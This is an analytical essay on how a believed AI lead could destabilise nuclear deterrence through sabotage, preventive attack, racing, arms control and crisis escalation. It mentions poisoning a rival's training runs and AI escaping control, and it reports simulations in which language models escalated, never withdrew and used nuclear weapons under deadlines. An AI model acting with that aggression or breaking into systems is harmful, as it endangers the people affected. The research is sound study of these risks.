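Doubt about the lead usually favours waiting. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that a reported breakthrough is real, q falls from 60% to 30%, and a strike would do the rival more harm than good. Waiting also lets the rival learn more. Suppose it cannot use sabotage and is 90% sure of the breakthrough. It would lose 516 on average by striking now and 540 by never striking. If it could wait six months, learn whether the breakthrough is real and strike only if it is, it would lose 486 on average, so it should wait. But if the leader will have dispersed its computers by then, so that a strike would no longer work, the rival has to choose now, and it strikes because its average loss is lower that way.

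This helps to explain a disagreement in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, partly because it pushes developers to neglect safety. In the example, doubt is fairly harmless while the rival can safely wait, but a faster race leaves it less time to do so. Kreps's argument therefore depends on transparency increasing along with speed, which seems unlikely if governments come to treat their best AI as a military secret.

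In his own chapter in the volume, Fearon doesn't think AI will create the conditions for the problem he described. He expects nuclear-armed states with well-configured forces to remain very hard to invade or coerce, so that even a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain limited leverage over them. In the example, he would set q close to zero. But Karl Mueller of RAND, also in the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A rival that wrongly put q at 60% would behave just as it would if that estimate were correct.

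### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond to a dangerous lead with sabotage. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by covertly spoiling the training of its models or, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Rivals would have a reason to intervene even if they trusted the leader's intentions, because an AI that escaped its control would threaten them too. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

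Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that this sequence slows AI development by six months or more. He treats the claims as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate.

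Six months would give a rival time to deploy its quickest countermeasures, such as netting and decoys, but not to build new submarines. It would have time for those only if it could repeat the sabotage for years.

Critics doubt that a state could know when to act. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that Chinese espionage is good, that American AI companies are probably not secure enough to keep China out, and that a takeoff lasting months or years would leave time to notice. He concedes that observing a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. The difficulty of predicting effects is a serious problem for nuclear weapons, because a spy might steal a whole model and still not learn whether the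 leader's armed forces had combined it with radar images to find launchers.

There is also no obvious threshold at which the rival would respond. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but computing capacity and the size of training runs grow gradually, so the leader could keep taking steps that were each too small to justify a response. Delaney replies that ambiguity can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Delaney adds that the rival can show what it won't tolerate as it goes, by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate before it does anything worse. This works only if the leader realises who is attacking it and why, so the rival has to give up some of the deniability that made sabotage less risky.

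Computing can be dispersed, and Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But Delaney thinks computing is still centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage. The leader could move to underground data centres or spread training across many sites, but either would take time and money and might let the rival catch up anyway.

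Delaney also mentions sabotage that needs few targets, in which the rival plants malicious code in the leader's training runs or merely claims to have done so. The leader might then stop trusting its own models for sensitive work. This could be especially effective against counterforce, because even a small doubt about whether a disarming strike would succeed makes the strike much harder to justify. The leader could reduce that doubt by checking the system's results against independent sources.

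The most serious objection to MAIM is that it risks escalation. Mazarr argues that it reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side could gain from striking first. MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to attack over ambiguous evidence, and he and two colleagues warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their response to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, so the useful question is how to stabilise the threats.

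They are probably right that some sabotage would occur, because its drawbacks are so small compared with those of the alternatives. It is much less clear that sabotage would stop a determined leader. The leader also faces an awkward choice about security, because better protection could push the rival from sabotage to a missile strike. In the example, if better security cut the chance of successful sabotage from 30% to 5%, while a strike still had a 60% chance of working, a rival with q at 60% would switch. For much the same reason, Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might want. But few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable technology easy to attack.

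### Preventive attack

A preventive attack on an AI programme would aim to stop the leader from becoming stronger. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 for a similar reason, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States in the late 1940s and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered preventive attacks on rivals that had nuclear weapons or were developing them, and decided against it.

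In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the race to AGI could lead to preventive war. They judged war unlikely, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A second version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

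This finding reverses the usual expectation that a laggard would attack out of desperation. One likely reason is that a state that already had AGI would be attacking a weaker opponent, perhaps with better weapons and defences, whereas a laggard would be attacking a stronger one that could hit back. The finding implies that trying to catch up could be dangerous for a rival. If China came close to matching an American breakthrough, it would be better able to restore its deterrent, but it would also give Washington a stronger reason to attack its data centres first.

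The laggard's position is hard partly because of geography. If Mazarr is right about the number of targets, China could cripple American AI by force only with nuclear weapons, which would mean risking destruction to avoid possible subordination. Mueller agrees that wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious. He is more worried about small or deniable attacks, which a state may think it can get away with. If a state has almost nothing to lose by attacking, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying.

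Threatening to respond in kind may not help the leader either. Mueller and two RAND colleagues point out that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept the loss of both sides' data centres, because the leader would lose more. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and that threat would be harder to believe after a limited attack.

Desperate leaders can still disregard these calculations. Mueller compares Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race with those of Japan in 1941, who started a disastrous war because they found the alternative intolerable. Much would also depend on how much leaders thought the winner would gain. In a RAND exercise about the race to AGI, described in *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on how much the first country would gain influenced how seriously they considered responses that might destabilise relations with China.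 The newsletter Import AI warns that when advisers explain to governments how powerful AI might become, they help leaders prepare for it but could also make them more willing to attack.

### Rushing to deploy first

A rival could also try to deploy first, even with AI that it doesn't fully trust. Tan models this as preemption, meaning deploying AGI before the other side does, not attacking it. In the model, if a disaster would harm both sides equally whoever caused it, making the disaster worse does not persuade either side to wait.

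A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the first state to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 100 if it can control the system, and that the second gets nothing. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that the system goes out of control and each state loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth −460 on average, while letting the other side deploy is worth −500. Each state therefore prefers to go first, although both would be much better off if neither did. If each state loses 10,000 in the disaster instead, the figures are −4,960 and −5,000, and the advantage of going first is still 40. Tan calls the range in which states rationally deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the incentive to go first stays the same.

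The result depends on each state assuming that the other will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If holding back led the other side to take more care and cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 40%, waiting would be the better choice, worth −400. Tan contrasts the paper's result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides decide whether to race at all and a large enough risk of disaster can make mutual restraint stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation. Fear of a common disaster may therefore encourage restraint before a race begins, but much less once each side believes the other will not stop.

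Whether the second state gets nothing, as Tan assumes, also depends on counterforce. A state that kept a working deterrent would still control its own territory and government after losing the race, so it would have less reason to gamble on AI that might escape control. If the state instead expected the winner to disarm it, Tan's assumption would be much closer to the truth.

### Agreements

A treaty could limit the hardware that counterforce needs, the computing behind it, or both. Interceptors are the easiest to limit because other states can see them. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each side to 200 interceptors, and two years later they lowered the limit to 100. In the earlier missile-defence example, 100 interceptors would be enough against 15 surviving warheads without decoys, but far too few if each warhead came with ten convincing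 decoys. A similar limit could therefore protect a rival that had good decoys and enough surviving missiles. But the treaty also illustrates the commitment problem, because the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice and Russia could not stop it.

Sensors are harder to limit because compliance is difficult to verify. Cold War analysts proposed sanctuaries in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines, but a government would struggle to prove that its attack submarines had stayed out. An inspector also cannot tell from the outside of a radar satellite what software will process its images.

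AI is an extreme case of this difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and inspections intrusive enough to tell them apart would expose industrial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Members would use distinct hardware or technical markers in their military systems so that others could recognise those systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for access to markets and government resources. This could help with weapons that states deploy openly, but a state secretly developing software to find launchers would have a strong reason to leave the markers off.

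Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching to each AI chip a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or restrict what it could do in future. States that distrusted each other could design it together. They could also use two processors, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. An international body would watch the factories, and inspectors would examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in detail.

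At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices slipped into production. The chance rises to 95% with 3,000 devices but is only 0.1% with a single device. Aarne and Petrie note that one device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the system. This suggests that hardware guarantees would be better at limiting the training of new models, which takes huge numbers of chips, than at controlling what a state does with a model it already has. States would also have to account for the AI chips made before the system existed.

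In principle, such guarantees could ease the commitment problem. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor that lacks this rule. A rival would have no reason to trust a published policy, but it might trust a rule enforced by chips that its own engineers helped make. Delaney doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much.

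The main objection to any such agreement is that a state that expects to win has little reason to stop racing, and its rival can offer it little in return. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing is better whatever the other side does. But they argue that these payoffs understate the danger of racing. If the risk of war or of losing control cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a state whose rival held back would do better to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, the race itself could provoke a great-power war.

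Washington also has a lot to gain from a negotiated slowdown, because an outcome in which both countries survive as major powers would meet most American objectives. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably agree to limit its own. Washington could also accept a limit on interceptors alone, which would preserve the economic benefits of AI while making a disarming strike much riskier.

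The states could also agree to share the benefits, which is one of Tan's two remedies. In the simplified example, giving the second state 40% of the prize would remove the advantage of going first. But a promise to share has the same weakness as other promises by a rising state, since the winner might not keep it. Tan's other remedy, making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, works better for companies than for governments, because no court above governments could make them pay.

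These arguments are strongest while neither side knows who will win. Once one state is confident of its lead, it has much less to gain from a deal. The weaker state may hesitate too, because a limit on computing could make its disadvantage permanent. A deal is therefore most likely early on, although that is also when governments are least convinced they need one.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. This alternative, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, doesn't depend on winning the race, slowing it or trusting the other side. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but includes formal American and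 Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes.

AGI Rideout is written for the United States, but a rival could follow the same approach. In the example with q at 60%, suppose the rival spends 20 on dispersing its launchers and protecting its command network, and this halves the chance of later subordination to 30%. Its average loss falls to 320, compared with 440 from sabotage and 540 from a missile strike. A 30% chance of subordination is also too low to justify the strike. If the leader also protects its data centres, cutting a strike's chance of success from 60% to 30%, then striking would not be worthwhile even if subordination were certain.

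Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI programmes staying vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that no state can maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. Resilience seems the better choice for most nuclear states, because it reduces the incentive to strike without anyone having to judge exactly how far ahead the leader is. It could fail if AI advanced so quickly that new countermeasures always arrived too late. If Amodei is right that only states with comparably powerful AI could counter AI-enabled weapons, resilience would be a poor option for Russia or North Korea, although cheap measures such as dispersal would still help them.

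### Signs of what a rival is choosing

Outsiders would have to infer a rival's choice from evidence that often has more than one explanation.

| Option | What it might look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Unexplained failures at data centres, intrusions into their power or control systems | Accidents, crime or ordinary espionage |
| Preventive attack | Military plans and exercises aimed at AI infrastructure, official ultimatums about AI | Preparations for a war over something else, such as Taiwan |
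| Deploying first | Shorter safety testing, rapid use of new models by the armed forces | Commercial pressure |
| Agreement | Offers to accept inspections at home, money for research on verification | An attempt to slow the leader down |
| Riding it out | More mobile launchers, decoys and submarine patrols, backup command posts | Preparations for a first strike |

Offers to accept inspections are among the more informative signs, because inspections would harm a state that was only pretending. Intrusions into AI companies are among the least informative. Mueller notes that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it. China would then want to steal American research and would have good reason not to damage the companies producing it.

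Official statements are useful mainly as evidence of what governments believe. If a government said publicly that a foreign lead in AI threatened its nuclear deterrent, it would be preparing its own officials and the leader for a response. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading and applying AI matters as much as having the best model, and they don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

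Those beliefs could change quickly after a striking demonstration, or because the leader keeps claiming that its AI will bring it military dominance. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for it if its rival already feels insecure. He doubts that Washington could enforce such restraint, because AI companies have strong reasons to make these claims when seeking investment.

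## How a crisis could escalate once the lead is believed

A government that has heard for years that a rival's AI can find its missiles will enter its next crisis believing it, whether or not it is true. In peacetime it has time to hide its forces better, negotiate or even consider a preventive attack on the AI programme. In a crisis it may have days to judge whether the rival is about to attack, and only minutes once its sensors detect incoming missiles. The main danger in a crisis is therefore preemption, in which a state strikes first because it believes the other side is about to attack.

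### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether the fear of being attacked first could lead two rational governments into a war that neither wanted. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

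A state's temptation to strike first depends on what it gains by doing so. Suppose the rival would suffer a loss of 80 if it started a nuclear war, 100 if it absorbed a first strike, and nothing if the crisis ended peacefully. Striking first is less bad than being struck first because the rival can use weapons it would otherwise lose. If it thinks the leader will attack with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is p × 100, so it does better by striking first once p is above 80%. If its forces are secure, it can strike just as well after an attack as before one. Both losses are then 100, and it has no reason to go first even if it is sure that an attack is coming.

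A threshold of 80% is high, so a rival in this position would usually wait. The leader's threshold can be much lower, because counterforce makes going first valuable. If the leader would lose 30 after a disarming strike but 100 after absorbing the rival's first strike, striking first reduces its expected losses once it thinks an attack is more than 30% likely. Better counterforce lowers this threshold further. The state that is ahead may therefore be more tempted to preempt than the desperate weaker state people tend to worry about.

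| Rival's forces | Leader's loss if it strikes first | Leader's threshold | Rival's loss if it strikes first | Rival's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 30 | 30% | 80 | 80% |
| Dispersed | 70 | 70% | 95 | 95% |
| Secure | 100 | None | 100 | None |

In every row, each state loses 100 if the other strikes first.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's, a possible "multiplier" effect that Schelling examined. Suppose each side sees a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear makes a side half a point more likely to strike. Each side then adds 2.5 points for the other's fear, 1.25 for the other's fear of its own fear, and so on, for a total of 10%. If each point of fear adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the total is 50%. With secure forces, the total stays at 5%.

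The multiplier has an effect only when there is some uncertainty. If both sides knew the rival's threshold was 80%, raising its fear from 5% to 10% would change nothing. In practice, neither government knows the other's threshold or how its officers would behave under pressure.

### Why a false belief is enough

The rival acts on its own estimate of these losses. Suppose the leader's software can find only a few of the rival's launchers, so the rival would lose 100 whether it struck first or second. If the rival's generals believe the leader's boasts, and expect to lose 80 by striking first and 100 by striking second, the rival has the same 80% threshold as a state that really is exposed. Likewise, a leader that wrongly trusts its own software will act as if its threshold were 30%, and will discover the mistake when the rival retaliates.

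A mistaken belief in the lead is difficult to correct. A denial is weak evidence, because a state that had the capability and wanted to keep it secret would deny it too. The supposed leader may also prefer not to correct the belief if it brings concessions. If that state is bluffing, it may be slow to notice the danger, since it knows that no attack is coming and may not see why its rival is so frightened.

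Something similar happened in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83 while Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were afraid of the United States.

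### A demand, then dispersal

In a hypothetical crisis, the rival has blockaded a disputed island, and the leading state demands that it lift the blockade within ten days. The leading state's officials tell journalists that AI has made mobile missiles much easier to find. The leading state doesn't intend to strike unless it thinks the rival is about to. The rival's launchers are in their garrisons, where its generals think they are exposed.

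At this point the rival might put the chance of an attack at 20%, far below its threshold, and escalation is easiest to stop. The leading state can ask for less or offer something in return, as Kennedy did when he offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, and its officials can stop talking about launchers. Dropping the deadline would also help, because it gives the rival a date by which it must finish its precautions.

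Instead, the rival sends its launchers onto the roads. Once they have dispersed, both sides are safer, because the thresholds in the table rise to 70% and 95%. The dangerous period is the few hours before dispersal is complete. Suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance of war. If the launchers were staying put, it could wait until it was sure and then strike, for an average loss of 15 (half of 30), compared with 30 for striking now. But if waiting means facing dispersed launchers, the average loss is 35 (half of 70), and striking now looks better. A leader that puts the chance of war below about 43% would still wait.

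The rival could avoid most of this danger by routinely dispersing some launchers in calm times, so that a crisis would bring no sudden change. It could also announce the movement and describe it as defensive. The leading state could help by keeping its own bombers and submarines where they were.

### Launch on warning

The rival's generals doubt that the dispersed launchers are hidden, so they order the crews of the silo-based missiles to fire if sensors report an attack. The leading state can no longer count on destroying those missiles in their silos, but peace now depends on a warning system. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that such a system can lead officers to mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common.

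A crisis also gives the rival more reason to believe an alarm. Suppose its warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If the rival puts the chance of attack that day at 1%, it should put the chance that the same alarm is real at about 91%, which is above its 80% threshold.

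*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the best-known case. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen. An officer who expected a precise attack planned by AI might find a small number less reassuring.

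A second type of sensor is the best protection against false alarms. Suppose that ground radar also detects 99% of attacks. If the satellites raise an alarm but the radar then finds nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. But checking with radar takes time. If an intercontinental missile arrives in 30 minutes, confirming the attack takes 15 and carrying out the order takes 5, the government has 10 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, which leaves no time to decide. A government can safely ignore an uncertain alarm only if it trusts some of its weapons to survive, and the AI lead has damaged that trust.

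### Delegation of launch authority

The rival's leaders may also expect the first missiles, or a cyberattack, to cut them off from their forces, so they may authorise field commanders to fire if they lose contact and see signs of a nuclear attack. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders similar authority in the late 1950s. Delegation makes a strike on the leadership less attractive, as the Soviet Perimeter system was also meant to do.

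Delegating launch authority also gives more people the chance to start a nuclear war by mistake. If each of 100 commanders has an independent 0.1% chance of firing wrongly during the crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Requiring two officers to agree at each post would cut that chance to about 0.01% if their errors were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because both officers would hear the same rumours and be cut off from the same radio contact. But a second officer can still prevent a launch. In October 1962, by some accounts, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo when American ships were harassing the submarine and it had lost contact with Moscow. Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly talked him out of it.

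The rival can limit the risk by delegating authority to only a few commanders and letting it expire after the crisis. The risk also depends heavily on what the leader does to the rival's networks. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine had already raised fears for the security of nuclear command and control. Even if the leader broke into the rival's networks only to spy, it might accidentally disable a communications link, and the commanders at the other end could not tell this from the first move of an attack. If the leader left those networks alone during a crisis, it would lose some intelligence but remove one of the most likely causes of an accidental launch.

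### Interference with satellites

The rival's launchers still have to move under the leader's radar satellites, so the rival starts to jam those satellites. Until now it has acted only on its own forces. The jamming is meant to disrupt tracking, but the leader can't be sure that its missile-warning satellites won't be next. Some satellites also serve both nuclear and conventional missions.

The jamming also threatens the leader's advantage. The leader's knowledge of where the launchers are goes out of date within an hour, so officers who believe in the capability can argue that the president must use it today or lose it, a pressure that only the rival faced before the crisis.

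Both sides have ways to stop escalating at this point. The rival can jam satellites without destroying them, limit the jamming to its own territory, and say publicly that it will leave warning satellites alone. The leader can keep its warning system separate from the satellites it uses for tracking, so that losing one doesn't disable the other. It can also accept the loss of tracking, which would be easy if it had never planned to attack.

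### How the leader reads the evidence

The leader's intelligence agencies now report that the rival has dispersed its launchers, put its silo-based missiles on hair-trigger alert, loosened control over its commanders and jammed satellites. A state might do all of this either because it was preparing a first strike or because it feared one.

Suppose the leader began the crisis with a 5% estimate that the rival would attack, and that an attacker would take all these steps 90% of the time. If the president's advisers think a merely frightened rival would take them 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. If they think a frightened rival would take them only 10% of the time, it should rise to about 32%, which is above the leader's original threshold of 30%. The same evidence can therefore lead to different estimates depending on whether the advisers understand how frightening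 their own side looks.

Even then, several things could keep the president from striking. If the launchers have finished dispersing, the threshold for striking has risen to a 70% chance of attack. If she sees a 10% chance that the strike will fail completely, with a loss of 100 for her country, her expected loss from striking rises from 30 to 37, and a 32% chance of attack is no longer enough. An officer can also decline to match the other side's alert. During Able Archer, American intelligence noticed unusual readiness among Soviet air units in Eastern Europe. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response, and the exercise ended quietly.

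History suggests that restraint is more likely than the spiral. The political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars since 1816 and found only three, and no state has used nuclear weapons to preempt an attack. Leaders in nuclear crises have often become more careful as war came closer. But none of them faced a rival they thought could destroy most of their arsenal in half an hour, so the record is less reassuring about a crisis in which both sides believe in the lead.

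### Allies and other nuclear states

The leader's allies would be involved from the start. They may host its radars and bases, which the rival could attack more easily, and with less risk of all-out retaliation, than targets in the leader's homeland. Fear of such attacks could lead the allies to press for a settlement. Allies with their own nuclear weapons might raise their alert levels as a precaution. The rival would then see several forces preparing at once and could not easily tell whether they were coordinating.

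Other nuclear states would have to protect themselves too. If the crisis were between the United States and China, Russian leaders would know that software able to find Chinese launchers could probably find theirs. India might respond to China's dispersal by dispersing its own forces, and Pakistan might then do the same. If five states each had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken launch during the crisis, the chance of at least one would be about 5%.

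American land-based missiles fired at China would pass over Russia, so Russia's warning system would detect many missiles coming towards the country. Officials in Moscow would have a few minutes to decide whether the missiles would hit Russia or pass over it. Washington could tell them that China was the target, but they would have to trust a government that had just launched a nuclear attack.

Outsiders could also calm a crisis. A state that held its alert level steady would give its neighbours one less reason to raise theirs. A state with a separate warning system could tell the rival that it had detected no launch, which would serve the same purpose as the second sensor in the earlier example. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system, but systems that share a design could make the same errors.

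### Confidence and the use of AI

The same loss of confidence could affect how the rival uses AI in its own nuclear forces. Horowitz argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. A state that expects its weapons to survive an attack has time for people to check a warning. If it expects to lose them within minutes, it has a reason to automate that check and any other step that delays its response.

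Horowitz adds that users of a new technology tend to expect too much of it at first and stop looking for its errors, and that they may later trust it less than it deserves. If a rival rushed AI into its warning system out of fear of the leader, it would probably do so while it still trusted the technology too much. It would also have little real data to test the system on because, as Horowitz discusses in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), nuclear applications rely on simulated data.

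AI could also make a crisis safer. Horowitz accepts that the risks might make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms, and that better systems could be safer and more reliable in some uses. AI might compare many sensors quickly enough to give leaders more time. If it cut false alarms in the earlier example from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in a month-long crisis would fall from about 3% to 0.3%. But an alarm on a crisis day would seem 99% likely to be real instead of 91%, so an officer in Petrov's position would have less reason to doubt a false one. The improvement would still be worth having, provided the government didn't use it as a reason to drop the human check.

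Horowitz's argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but it is a prediction, and he acknowledges that evidence about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is at best only starting to appear. The United States is also an awkward case for the argument, because it shows that a state can trust its arsenal as a whole and still take risks to save the most exposed part. Its submarines gave it one of the most secure second-strike forces in the world, yet it kept its silo-based missiles ready to launch before an attack could reach them, and computer errors in 1979 and 1980 produced false warnings of large Soviet attacks.

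If he is right, a leading state has a selfish reason to leave its rival's deterrent alone. The more it undermines the rival's confidence in that deterrent, the more likely it is that the safety of its own cities will depend on software the rival adopted in a hurry.

### Simulated crises between language models

Because nobody can run a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, some researchers have simulated one with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

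On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each gave a public signal and took a private action, and the two didn't have to match. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the model whose action it had changed. The opponent couldn't tell the accident from a deliberate attack, and the leading state has the same problem when its satellites stop working.

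Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were credible, the conflict sped up. Payne found that the taboo on nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines made a large difference to the results. Excluding games against copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all six open-ended games but only two of six with a limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. A rival that expects its deterrent to fail by a certain date is in a similar position.

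The games are weak evidence about what governments would do. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, which no model in the games would have done, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The models had no cities to lose, and every game produced a winner, whereas real crises can end without a clear one. The twenty-one games provide far fewer than twenty-one independent cases, because only three models played them and each model plays similarly from game to game. The models' training data presumably included Schelling's work, so play that resembles his theory may be a repetition of it and not independent support for it.

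Payne cites a similar finding from a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The results bear more directly on what would happen if a frightened government asked a model for advice, but even there they apply to particular models, and companies have since released newer ones.

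### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have slowly begun to discuss these risks. Their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. But that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, while Horowitz describes it more narrowly as an agreement on human control, which would leave room for AI in warning and analysis.

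On the narrow reading, the agreement would rule out a threat that a machine carries out by itself. It would change little in the crisis described above, where people made every decision, because an officer with a few minutes to act on a computer's warning is still a human in control. A newer understanding has the same limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure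 could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

In September 2026 the two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first dialogue had taken place shortly before, as part of trade consultations. Two months later Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

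The channel seems best suited to accidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in the other country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. In the invented crisis, such quick notice could help if an AI agent had disabled the rival's communications by mistake.

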